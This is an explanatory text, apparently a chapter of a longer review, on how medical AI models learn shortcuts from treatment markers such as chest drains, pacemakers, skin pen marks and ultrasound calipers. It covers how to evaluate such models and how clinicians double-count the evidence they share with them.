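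A model's measured performance also depends on whether it is evaluated per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version of the model, without local training, had an AUROC of 0.86 based on each patient's highest score. The AUROC was 0.62 when the predictions were assessed hour by hour, as staff would experience them, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

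A warning that comes before the official onset of sepsis is not necessarily ahead of the staff. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Dutta and colleagues' model, at its best-balanced threshold, typically gave 3.4 hours' notice of a similar onset time. The clinicians may have suspected sepsis sooner in prepared cases than they would on a busy ward, but the gap is large enough that notice before onset is a poor measure of what the model adds.

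Yang and colleagues propose a stricter test for claims that a model detects a change before staff do. Reviewers judge whether a patient was getting worse using only what was in the record at a given hour. For example, they might see everything available by 06:00 on the third day after pancreatic surgery, without knowing whether the patient later had complications. Their judgements do not depend on whether anyone treated the patient, so a patient whose decline staff missed can still count as a case. This review takes a lot of work for sepsis but is easier for pneumothorax, since a radiologist can reread the film for air.

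### Testing an image model against its marker

Sepsis researchers have to guess from clinical orders when staff first recognized sepsis. A chest drain, however, is visible on the X-ray, so anyone with drain labels can calculate how well a program would perform if it looked only for the drain. This marker-only baseline is the average of the share of diseased X-rays that show the drain and the share of healthy X-rays that don't.

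Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, compared three of their own algorithms on films from a Munich hospital, with the public program CheXNet as a reference. All the patients were lying down, which makes a pneumothorax harder to see. Drains appeared on 507 of the 677 films with a pneumothorax on one side (74.9%) and on 293 of the 2,302 films without one (12.7%). The baseline from drains alone is therefore (0.749 + 0.873) / 2 = 0.811, which the paper does not give.

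| Model | Training labels for pneumothorax | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Drain-only program | None | 0.811 |
| CheXNet and Algorithm 0 | Taken from reports | 0.778 at most |
| Algorithm 1 | Outlines of the pneumothorax on 47% of positive films, reports for the rest | 0.726 |
| Algorithm 2 | Outlines on all positive films | 0.877 |

Only Algorithm 2 beat the drain. The others could have learned nothing about lungs and scored better by looking for tubes.

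A low score does not prove that a model relies on the marker, though, since the lung reader in the earlier example also fell below its baseline. Scoring patients with and without the marker separately tests this directly. Algorithm 1's AUROC was 0.767 when the pneumothorax films showed a drain and 0.601 when they did not, while Algorithm 2's was 0.892 and 0.831. Algorithm 1 could not distinguish undrained pneumothorax films from healthy films that showed a drain. Algorithm 2 did significantly better, at least for pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm.

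All the algorithms read the same films, so these differences come from the models. It is less clear which part of the training caused them. Algorithm 2 had more outlines, but its training films also came from several hospitals, including 3.4% from the hospital that supplied the test set. Algorithm 1 had outlines for nearly half of its positive films and still relied heavily on drains. The team also included staff from Siemens Healthineers, which developed the prototypes.

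The commercial system that Seah and colleagues tested is at the other end of the range. Drains appeared on 101 of the 166 studies with a simple pneumothorax and on 179 of the other 2,391, which gives a baseline of about 0.77, far below the system's 0.981. The system's performance also held up on patients without a drain. This is stronger evidence, because the team had removed drained patients from both the diseased and the healthy group, so detecting drains could not help.

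Seah and colleagues did not report results separately for patients with a drain, so a chest ward could not use the study to decide whether the system can track a lung as it heals.

When the record shows what staff have already done, researchers can split patients accordingly and score a model on each group. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* scores a model for triage nurses separately on patients whom staff had begun to screen for sepsis within 30 minutes of triage and on those they had not. The nurse could learn something new from the model only in the unscreened group.

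A good AUROC within the undrained group is not quite enough, because hospitals set one alarm threshold for all patients. A model may rank undrained films well but score them all too low, which is the error Kina and Petersen found. At a threshold suited to the average film, it would then miss many undrained pneumothoraces. A buyer should ask what share of these the model flags at the threshold the hospital will use.

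### Whether the alarms do any good

AUROC also takes no account of what a false alarm costs. Net benefit does. It counts the correct alarms and subtracts the false ones, weighted by how much the user minds them:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Here t is the lowest probability of disease at which the user would want an alarm. A radiologist who would open at most nine healthy films early to find one pneumothorax has a t of 10%, so net benefit subtracts one ninth of a correct alarm for each false one. Never raising an alarm has a net benefit of 0.

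The result depends on which alarms count as correct, which in turn depends on the target condition. The table uses hospital A's 1,000 films. The lung reader is a hypothetical model that finds 15 of the 20 undrained pneumothoraces and raises 50 false alarms. For simplicity, the last two rows assume that an alarm on a drained patient helps nobody, although it could help when a drain is blocked.

| Program | What counts as correct | Correct alarms | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 films |
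|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain-only | Any pneumothorax | 80 | 45 | 75 |
| Drain-only | Pneumothorax without a drain | 0 | 125 | −14 |
| Lung reader | Pneumothorax without a drain | 15 | 50 | 9 |

The drain detector looks excellent under the first definition, but under the second the hospital would be better off without it, because every alarm sends the radiologist to a patient who is already being treated.

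Dutta and colleagues found that the new Epic model had a positive net benefit only at low values of t, where false alarms matter little. The model therefore suits a hospital where an alert prompts a nurse to check the patient, but its alerts are a poor reason to start antibiotics automatically.

The calculation assumes that people act on each alert and that acting helps. A nurse who has seen 24 false alerts may ignore the next one, and a doctor may have been about to order the same test anyway. Running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, can show whether it would have identified the problem before the staff did. To learn whether the alerts help patients, a hospital has to compare care with and without them.

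## What radiologists' use of clinical context does and does not justify

Radiologists usually know something about the patient when they read a film, because the doctor who requests it gives a reason, such as "chest pain, pneumothorax?" or "check drain position". The best argument for letting models use treatment markers is that if radiologists may consider what their colleagues suspected and did, a model should be allowed to use the drain it detects in the same film.

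In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024), Lasko, Strobl and Stead point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered a film and why, and a pathologist wants to know where on the body a tissue sample came from and why a colleague took it. They argue that if a model can infer such things from its inputs, "there is no reason why it shouldn't use them to improve its performance". They see little use in accusing models of cheating, since nothing in training separates the effects of a disease from the effects of a hospital's routines.

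They also warn against removing every feature whose link to disease varies between hospitals. Staff decide which tests to run, when, and on which machine, so local practice affects nearly everything in a patient's record. Removing all of that would leave a model with little to use, and they expect the effect on performance could be "disastrous". This is a prediction, since they know of no experiment that measures how much local practice contributes to failures at new hospitals, compared with avoidable errors in development. The warning is also more convincing for health records than for chest films. A record consists largely of things that staff chose to do or write down, but most of a film shows the patient's body, so a model that ignores the drain can still use the image of the lung.

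### Separating local practice from disease

Lasko, Strobl and Stead propose keeping the unstable information and limiting the influence of the site. They define a site as a place at a particular time, so the same hospital five years later counts as a different site. They would divide the work between two models.

A Process Model takes the recorded data, including the gaps where nobody ordered a test, and estimates the patient's underlying state. Each hospital trains its own, because the model has to fit that hospital's habits. A Disease Model then makes the diagnosis from the estimated state alone. Diseases should behave in much the same way everywhere, so hospitals can share this model and pool their data to train it. The Process Model estimates P(C, E | O, T, S), where C and E are the causes and effects of the disease, O is what staff observed, T is the site, and S is the decisions about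 what to record and when. The Disease Model estimates P(Z, Y | C, E), where Z is the disease and Y is the label. The design works if the site gives no further information about the disease once C and E are known.

Their best example is a program that read three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommended whether to refer the patient to a specialist. It was wrong in 5.5% of cases on its original type of scanner and 46% on another type. The program had two models. One drew a map of the tissue layers from the raw scan, and the other made the recommendation from the map. When the developers retrained only the first model on images from the new scanner, the error rate fell to 3%.

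For a chest film, the Process Model would need to learn how strongly a drain indicates air around the lung at each hospital, such as a likelihood ratio of 16 at the invented hospital A and 3 at hospital B. It would use the local figure to help estimate whether there is air around the lung, and pass that estimate to the second model. This is harder than the retinal case, where the developers knew that the hidden state was a set of tissue layers and could label them by hand. Nobody can outline on a film why a tube is there or how long ago a doctor inserted it. Lasko and colleagues acknowledge that if the first model's estimates are poor, information about the site leaks into the second. They knew of no full implementation in 2024, and they accept that updating a whole model with local data can also work well.

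Either approach could correct the weight a model gives to the drain at a new hospital, but the doctor who inserted the drain would still learn nothing new from its presence.

### Whether context makes radiologists more accurate

The comparison with radiologists assumes that context helps them. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 articles in which the same readers interpreted the same tests twice, once with information about the patient and once without. The information improved accuracy overall and never significantly reduced it. In some of the articles, readers found more disease without raising more false alarms. The gain was smaller in the ten articles that used patients' actual information than in the six that used plausible information made up by researchers.

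Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, came to a similar conclusion from 20 studies, 16 of them about accuracy. The studies were of moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9, and their results varied a lot. In one, eight readers' AUROC on 109 X-rays rose from 0.75 to 0.84 when they had the patient's history. In another, five readers interpreted 247 chest films about equally well with and without the history. The second study is more relevant here because it analyzed pneumothorax separately, and it found no significant change there.

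A history can also mislead readers. A 1981 study used seven chest cases with subtle abnormalities. Readers found 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84% when it hinted at them, but all nine of their false positives were also findings the history had suggested. In a study of CT scans, radiologists changed 19 of 100 reports after seeing the doctor's request. Most changes improved the report, but the report became less accurate in three of the five cases where the request was wrong.

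In another result from the review, nine readers looked for abnormalities on children's chest and abdominal films. Their detection score was 0.675 without any history, 0.745 when they read the history before looking, and 0.693 when they read it afterwards. The history seems to help mainly by guiding where readers look and what they look for, since the order should matter little if the history were just one more fact to add to the conclusion. A drain on the film may help a radiologist in the same way, by drawing attention to the side of the chest where air is most likely. This legitimate use of the drain differs from raising a score because a tube is present.

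In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, April 2026), a much larger dataset, 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries explained their reasoning aloud while reading chest films. Readers who mentioned the clinical context agreed with the original hospital report more often than those who did not, by 4.5 percentage points overall and by 16.0 points for pneumothorax. The difference was not significant for ten of the 14 categories, including pneumonia and fracture.

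The 16-point difference is weak evidence that clinical context helps readers see a pneumothorax. The team notes that for this finding the request often names or strongly implies the diagnosis. The radiologist who wrote the hospital report would normally have had the same request, so a reader who repeats its diagnosis will tend to match the report whether or not the air is visible. The films that came with context may also have been easier to read. When the team compared readers of the same film, those who mentioned the context agreed with the report only 1.38 points more often across all findings. Their agreement was better on 29.4% of films and worse on 26.7%.

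### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues (2006), in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*, warned that simple comparisons of reading with and without prior information can make a test look more accurate with the information when it is actually less accurate.

For example, suppose researchers tell a radiologist which patients at hospital A have a chest drain, and the radiologist calls all of them positive and everyone else negative without looking at the films. The radiologist's AUROC would be 0.875. If the same radiologist scored 0.80 by reading the films without that information, the experiment would show a gain of 0.075 from context, even though the radiologist had stopped reading the films. The treating doctor, who already knows about the drain, would lose a useful second opinion.

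Irwig and colleagues propose a fairer comparison, in which researchers combine the prior information with a reading made without knowledge of it, then with a reading made with that knowledge, and see which combination is more accurate. In the example, the drain plus an independent reading of the lungs would be much more accurate than the drain plus a reading that repeats what the drain already indicates. A hospital can evaluate a model the same way, by comparing the doctor's knowledge plus a score that uses the drain with the doctor's knowledge plus a score that ignores it.

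Readers who know the context may also report different evidence. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, tested this with 50 chest films of children, half of whom had bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways. Four expert paediatric radiologists rated the likelihood of the disease and marked which of its five typical features they could see. For the 26 films that were hard to classify, the researchers invented two histories, "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (rapid breathing) and "preoperative screen in a well child". Two experts saw each of these films with the first history, and the other two saw it with the second.

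The history changed the experts' diagnoses, and it also clearly affected the features they reported seeing. On the difficult films of healthy children, they marked the features as present or possibly present 28% of the time with a history of illness and 14% of the time with a healthy one. On the difficult films of children with bronchiolitis, the history made almost no difference (32% and 34%). The history influenced four first-year trainees about as much as the experts. The study was small and some of its analyses were borderline, so it is unclear whether the histories helped readers tell sick children from healthy ones or simply shifted their answers.

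Castillo and colleagues count a 1993 report on bronchiolitis, by three of the same researchers, among the studies in which history improved accuracy. But their own table describes more false positives and slightly worse overall performance with history. This inconsistency is a reason not to rely too heavily on their general conclusion.

Norman and colleagues do not object to a history influencing a radiologist's reading, provided the history is true. A faint mark is more likely to be disease in a child with a fever. But their result matters to anyone who combines the radiologist's findings with the same history, because the two are not independent evidence. For example, a radiologist who sees a drain may interpret a doubtful line beside it as the edge of a collapsed lung. The treating doctor may then take the reported line as confirmation, although the drain helped to produce that finding.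 This double counting can happen without any computer.

### Whether models use context as radiologists do

Even if radiologists are right to use context, a model given the same information may use it badly. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this in ten vision-language models, which take images and text together. Each model chose one of 12 answers for each of 240 chest films from a public collection, first from the image alone and then with different kinds of context. Some context was genuine, such as the original imaging request, and some was misleading, such as a request that a radiologist had rewritten to suggest another plausible finding.

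Eight of the ten models gave more correct answers with the original request than with the image alone, which supports the argument for context. With the misleading requests, all ten gave fewer correct answers than with the image alone.

The researchers then looked only at films that a model had answered correctly from the image and counted how often the added text changed the answer to a wrong one. On average, a misleading request did so in 45.6% of cases, a misleading earlier report in 60.9%, and a misleading draft note in 78.1%. After a misleading draft note, 85.3% of the wrong answers were the finding the note suggested. Misleading images, such as an earlier film from a different patient, also caused errors, but only 18% of these matched the finding the image implied. Even genuine or accurate context turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 28.8% of cases, averaged over five kinds of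 context.

These percentages make the models' initial correct answers look more reliable than they were. Accuracy from the image alone was only 8.3% to 35.8%, and some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses that any change to the question might have altered. The models also had to answer immediately with a single letter. In a small trial with GPT-5.5, a prompt that warned of possible conflicts reduced wrong switches. The makers of the three closed models have since released stronger ones, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The test did not include radiologists for comparison. Lee and colleagues also left support devices out of the possible answers, so the test does not show how these models treat a drain.

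Having access to clinical context is different from judging when to trust it. A radiologist who reads "known pneumothorax" in a request and sees a normal film can suspect that the request is out of date or belongs to another patient. Several of these models tended instead to give the answer in the text. A classifier that has only learned a fixed weight for the drain cannot make that judgement.

### What a single score leaves out

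Radiologists also differ from classifiers in how they report their conclusions. A radiologist can write "drain in place, no air visible" or "possible small pneumothorax, in view of the history". The referring doctor knows that the radiologist has read the request, and can phone to ask how much it influenced the report. A typical classifier returns a number such as 0.64. The same number could come from a drain on a film with no visible air, or from a clear rim of air on a film with no drain, and the two patients need different care.

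Radiologists are less transparent than this contrast suggests. The experts in the bronchiolitis study reported features that the history had helped them see, and they may not have been aware of its effect. In the CheXthought data, readers were asked to explain their reasoning as fully as possible but mentioned the context in only 54.9% of the readings where it was available. They may have used it without saying so in some of the others. Still, colleagues know roughly what information a radiologist had, and the report describes the film as well as giving a conclusion.

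A vision-language model can also describe the film and explain its answer, which could provide some of the information that a single number leaves out. But Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which such explanations sounded plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could mention the edge of the lung even if it had relied on the tube.

### Counting the drain twice

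Users who do not know what evidence a score is based on can easily count the same evidence twice. At hospital A, the drain has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the probability of a pneumothorax from 10% to 64%.

Suppose a doctor knows about the drain and has already reached 64%. The doctor then opens the result of a model that, unknown to the doctor, has used only the drain. The model also gives 64%. Since it started from 10%, its result looks like new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16, and a doctor who treats it that way multiplies the odds again:

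(1 / 9) × 16 × 16 = 256 / 9, or about 97%

The correct answer is still 64%, because both factors of 16 come from the same drain. A doctor who counted the drain twice for each of the 125 drained patients at hospital A would expect about 121 pneumothoraces instead of 80.

Counting the evidence twice is more dangerous for patients without a drain. Having no drain has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21 (20% divided by 95%), which lowers the probability of pneumothorax from 10% to 2.3%. Counting the drain's absence twice lowers the probability to 0.5%. Among the 875 undrained patients, this doctor would expect about 4 pneumothoraces instead of 20, and a warning system is supposed to find the other 16.

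Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the two signals are independent both among patients who have the disease and among those who do not. Suppose another model ignores the drain and finds signs of air with a likelihood ratio of 5. Starting from 10%, it would report 36%. If the signs of air are independent of the drain in this sense, the doctor should also multiply by the drain's likelihood ratio, which raises the odds to 80 to 9, or 90%. A doctor who assumed that the model had already taken the drain into account might accept the 36%, which is far too low. How a doctor should combine a score with their own knowledge therefore depends on whether the score includes the marker, and the doctor cannot tell that from the number alone.

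### How radiologists combine a score with their own reading

In practice, users do not multiply odds on paper. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured what 227 professional radiologists do instead. In the two-by-two design described in the August 2026 version, all the radiologists saw a chest film and, depending on the condition, also saw an AI model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, while the model had used only the film.

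The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The team compared these answers with a reference standard from five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Most participants read each film once, under a single condition. The team used two other groups to see how an individual's judgement changed. In one, 33 radiologists read the films of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the other, 35 radiologists read the films of 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

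Clinical history helped a little, bringing the radiologists' probabilities 4.0% closer to the standard. The five experts who set the standard had also seen the history, so part of the gain may come from both groups having the same information. The model's output made no significant difference on average, although the model alone agreed with the standard better than 78% of the radiologists did. The radiologists did use the output, as their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the model's. It helped when the model gave a finding a very low probability and hurt when the probability was intermediate, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

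To explain this, the team fitted a formula for how the radiologists updated their beliefs:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reader would have b and d both equal to 1, and would use a likelihood ratio for the AI's output that allowed for what the reader had already seen on the film. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists used the AI's output as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same film, and gave it much too little weight (b = 0.26, d = 0.88).

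A radiologist who ignores the overlap between their own reading and the model's prediction can revise their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients and the model gives a probability of 30%. On its own, the 30% is evidence for the finding. But if the radiologist has already seen a suspicious patch, and the model usually gives films with such patches 60%, the 30% is a reason to doubt the finding. The team estimated that treating the two signals as independent would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, the radiologists did worse with the AI than without it.

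The low weight these radiologists gave the AI's output limits the harm from double counting. If the doctor at hospital A updated as they did on average, seeing the drain-only score would move the doctor from 64% to about 77%, well short of 97%. But the same habit does harm when a score contains new information. Suppose the doctor gives a patient a 10% chance of pneumothorax, and a model detects air that the doctor has not noticed, with a likelihood ratio of 16. The doctor should move to 64% but would reach only about 23%. General scepticism about AI is therefore a poor defence against double counting, because it also makes doctors discount useful new findings.

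These two calculations extend the estimates well beyond what the experiment tested. Its main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a white area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest. It did not test drains or report results for X-rays that showed them. All patients were at their first encounter and had no earlier X-rays, so few are likely to have had a drain. The radiologists also varied widely, and 48% did better with the AI.

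The experiment is still the best available evidence on how experts handle overlapping information, and it suggests that telling radiologists in general terms what a model uses would not be enough to make them account for the overlap. The radiologists were told that the model used only the film, saw its output on 50 example patients, and had to pass a comprehension test before they began. They still treated its output as independent of their own reading of the same film. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone. They did not test whether radiologists would do better if they knew which part of the film had raised a particular score.

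## Applying the same checks to pacemakers, pen marks and other markers

A chest drain removes the condition it is evidence of, so the tube can still be on the X-ray after the air has gone. Blood pressure tablets, by contrast, control a disease that continues for years, and a pacemaker stays in the chest of someone whose heart condition also lasts. Some markers, such as a pen line around a mole, are not treatments and leave the disease as it was. With a new marker, it helps to ask first whether it comes from a treatment that ends the disease, because such a marker can remain after the disease has gone. The checks on target condition, timing, stability and added value then apply as before.

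### Pacemakers and heart failure

A pacemaker is a small device that corrects a slow heart rhythm. It sits under the skin near the collarbone, with wires running into the heart, and is easy to see on a chest X-ray. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, and fluid often collects in the lungs. Pacemakers and heart failure often occur together because age and heart damage can lead to both, some pacemakers treat heart failure directly, and years of pacing can weaken the heart.

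Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, gave pacemakers and heart failure as an example of a link that might mislead a model. They studied 1,296 patients at a large hospital who had developed acute respiratory failure, a dangerous lack of oxygen in the blood. At least two clinicians reviewed each patient's chart and X-rays and rated how likely heart failure was. Only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker, but a DenseNet-121 could identify them with an AUROC of 0.97.

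The team then built a training set of 757 cases in which every patient with heart failure had a pacemaker and nobody else did. They trained a second model on cases in which pacemakers and heart failure were unrelated, and tested both models on 111 patients in whom the two were also unrelated. The model trained on the skewed set was not significantly worse than the other (p = 0.70). In the same experiment with sex in place of pacemakers, training on the skewed set lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.66.

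That comparison could not show whether the pacemaker did any harm, because neither model had learned much about heart failure. The skewed model's AUROC was only 0.55, with error bars from 0.42 to 0.67, and only about 38 of its 757 training cases had heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues point out that there were few positive cases and that the error bars were wide.

They also tried to prevent shortcuts by training the network on large public collections of chest films, then on pneumonia in their own patients, and then adjusting only its last layer on the skewed heart failure data. This raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.86. But training on the public films alone raised it to 0.81, even when the whole network was then trained on the skewed data. Most of the gain therefore probably came from learning general features of chest films rather than from relying less on pacemakers. The test set had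 too few pacemakers for the team to measure how closely the scores followed them.

The experiment doesn't show how much a real model would rely on a pacemaker, but we can still use the checks to judge whether a pacemaker is valid evidence. A pacemaker passes the timing check more easily than a drain, because doctors implanted most pacemakers months or years before the patient arrived. Testing a model only on first films after arrival therefore removes most drains but few pacemakers.

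Whether a pacemaker is valid evidence depends on the target condition. Suppose a man with a pacemaker arrives in March with fluid on his lungs from heart failure, and again in October with pneumonia. His chest X-rays show the same pacemaker both times. On both visits, it is valid evidence that he has heart failure. It can't show that the cause of his low oxygen differs between the visits, although across many patients a pacemaker still makes heart failure a more likely cause.

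The link between pacemakers and heart failure probably has the same direction at every hospital, but its strength depends on how old the patients are and how many of them have a pacemaker for heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues accept that a link that holds across populations can be informative, such as the higher risk of pneumonia in older adults. Counting pacemakers among local patients with and without heart failure would show whether the link is strong enough to use.

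The emergency doctor usually knows about the pacemaker, but another doctor probably fitted it to correct a slow rhythm. It therefore does not simply reflect the emergency doctor's own diagnosis, as a drain often does. It can still be counted twice if the emergency doctor has already taken it into account.

### Pen marks around moles

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion with a purple surgical pen before a biopsy, when nobody yet knows whether it is cancer. A laboratory has to examine the tissue to find out. Doctors usually insert a drain, by contrast, after a diagnosis.

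*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin). The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without pen marks, and also cropped the images to remove the marks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

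| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pen marks | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With pen marks | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

This experiment isolates the marker's effect better than any of the drain studies, which had to compare different patients. It compared the same lesions with and without ink, so the ink is the most likely reason for the 41 extra false alarms.

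The AUROC fell by only 0.047 because the ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas, which left most of the ranking intact. But the alarm threshold did not change, so many more harmless moles scored above it. A buyer who looked only at AUROC would have missed most of the problem. The cropped images gave better results than the images without marks, so cropping must have removed other distractions as well.

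The researchers suspected that melanomas in the training images had more pen marks than harmless moles did, and advised against using marked images with such a classifier. In their test every lesion had a mark, so the mark had a likelihood ratio of 1 and carried no information. In a clinic where dermatologists mark only the lesions that worry them, a mark is evidence of melanoma. That evidence is weaker in a cautious clinic, where dermatologists take biopsies more readily and so mark many harmless moles.

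Whether pen marks are valid evidence again depends on the use. If the classifier helps a family doctor decide whether to refer a patient, the photograph will normally have no mark. The tested product did well on such photographs, finding 22 of the 23 unmarked melanomas. If a dermatologist marks a lesion before photographing it, the mark raises the score, but it is there because the dermatologist was already worried. Treating the higher score as a second opinion would count that worry twice. A researcher searching an archive for melanomas could use the marks, but the laboratory reports would be much better.

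Changing the target condition can remove most of the problem. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a model that distinguishes melanomas that have grown into the deeper skin from those confined to the surface layer. The researchers kept images with pen marks because every lesion in their data needed removal and none was benign, so the model could not use the marks to separate cancerous lesions from benign ones. They acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors outline thick, suspicious-looking melanomas more often. Counting the marks in the invasive and in situ groups would show whether they did.

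Vision-language models, a newer kind of model, can also respond to ink. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) ranked thousands of words by how strongly the matching visual pattern changed a model's answer. When they asked OpenFlamingo, an open research model, whether skin lesions were malignant, "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin) were among the top concepts. The images that best matched these words showed blue and purple pen marks.

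The team checked this by adding purple dots to computer-generated pictures of plain skin. The dots raised the model's estimate of malignancy for both light and dark skin. After the researchers added example cases to the prompt, the dots still raised the estimate for dark skin but not for light skin. OpenFlamingo is much weaker than current commercial models, so the size of the effect is poor evidence of how they would behave. But the finding suggests that a hospital should test a multimodal model with the exact prompt it plans to use, and on patients with different skin tones.

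### Measurement calipers on ultrasound images

Calipers are small marks that the person doing an ultrasound scan places on the edges of a structure to measure it. The machine often saves them as part of the image. They are not a treatment, and they cannot go out of date because they belong to one image. Whether a model may use them depends almost entirely on its task.

Calipers are a serious problem if the task is to find a lump. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images*, trained a program on 1,791 old images with calipers to find nodules, which are lumps in the thyroid gland. They tested it on 668 new images without calipers and on copies to which clinicians had added them. The program's mean average precision, which is 100 when a program finds every nodule without false detections, was 98.0 on the copies with calipers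 and 24.1 on the originals.

The calipers sit on the edges of the nodule, so they nearly give the answer. They also fail the timing check, because a clinician can place them only after finding the nodule. Yao and colleagues note that the markers would not exist when a hospital used the program to reduce clinicians' workload. When they replaced the calipers in the training images with synthetic texture, the score on the unmarked images rose to 84.3. The nodules were therefore learnable, but the first program could rely largely on the calipers during training.

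The same risk affects programs that outline breast lumps. The paper on *BUSClean*, a software package for cleaning breast ultrasound images, warns that such a program may only fill in the boundary between the calipers without learning to find a lump. It also notes that many papers based on a popular public dataset do not mention removing images with calipers.

Calipers can be harmless when the task is to judge a lump that someone has already found. Christiansen, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks*, trained a model to distinguish benign from malignant ovarian tumours, using images from 758 women in Stockholm. Calipers appeared in about 80% of the images of both kinds, so their likelihood ratio was about 1 and they gave the model almost no help in telling the tumours apart. The model detected 88.8% of malignant tumours on images with calipers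 and 89.6% on images without, and correctly classified 79.1% and 82.4% of benign ones, respectively. The images were not matched pairs, so this test is weaker than the one on pen marks, but the even spread of calipers also supports the conclusion that they were harmless here.

That balance comes from local practice. If examiners at another hospital measured only the tumours that worried them, calipers would be evidence of malignancy there, and a model trained on that hospital's images could learn to rely on the calipers.

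Developers can also use calipers openly. *Deep-Learning Algorithm for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* (2026) describes a model for thyroid nodules that a needle biopsy could not clearly classify as benign or malignant. A separate program finds the calipers and crops the image around them, and the model then assesses the nodule. By this stage a technologist has found and measured the nodule, so the calipers are available. However, the crop depends on where the technologist placed them.

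Calipers can also indicate which part of the body an image shows. *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (2023) found that in national databases of pregnancy scans, calipers and text were linked to the standard views that a model should recognise. That link is useful for sorting an archive by view, but it can't guide a sonographer towards the right view during a scan, because nobody has placed the calipers yet.

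### Wires on chest films

Janizek and colleagues also applied their ranking method to a multimodal model that classified chest films from CheXpert as normal or abnormal. One of the top concepts was "wiring". The films that best matched it showed medical devices such as pacemaker wires and ECG leads, which connect a patient to a heart monitor. The team called this an "obvious shortcut" because the model was using signs that "a doctor was suspicious that the patient was sick" instead of signs of disease.

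The method is reasonably good at finding what influences a model. The team tested it on artificial images where they could measure what a model relied on, including cases where a feature's link to the label had reversed since training. In those cases, it identified the direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations. However, the words it attaches to patterns can be misleading, as the "tattoo" example shows, and the team describes it as a way to generate hypotheses. They confirmed the effect of ink by adding dots to images, but their evidence on wiring comes mainly from the ranking itself and from looking at the best-matching films.

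If the model does rely on wires, the team's reason for calling this a shortcut fits ECG leads fairly well, since staff often attach them to patients they are worried about. It fits pacemakers less well, because a pacemaker may reflect a diagnosis from ten years ago rather than any suspicion about the patient's current illness. It is also unclear whether a film with a pacemaker should count as normal. If "abnormal" includes anything a radiologist would mention, the pacemaker is part of the target condition.

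Even ECG leads are unsuitable evidence only for some uses. A model that relied on them to order a queue of unread films would move monitored patients forward and push back an outpatient with an unnoticed tumour. They are also unsuitable for a second check, when the radiologist has already seen them. But a research office could reasonably use them to search an archive for patients who were seriously ill, and so could a hospital forecasting how many beds it will need.

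The stronger objection to leads is that, as with drains, their link to disease varies between hospitals. If a model is trained where staff monitor only patients who look ill, it can use leads as evidence of an abnormal film, but it would raise false alarms at a hospital that monitors almost everyone on arrival, where leads are almost no evidence of disease. This would happen even if the model's users did not mind learning what a doctor suspected.

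### An audit that decides the answer in advance

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, asked AI agents to look for shortcuts in pneumothorax diagnosis. They selected 1,152 CheXpert films, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. They then trained a simple classifier on top of RAD-DINO, an existing image network for radiology. Its accuracy was only 33.3% in the worst of the four combinations of drain and disease, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data.

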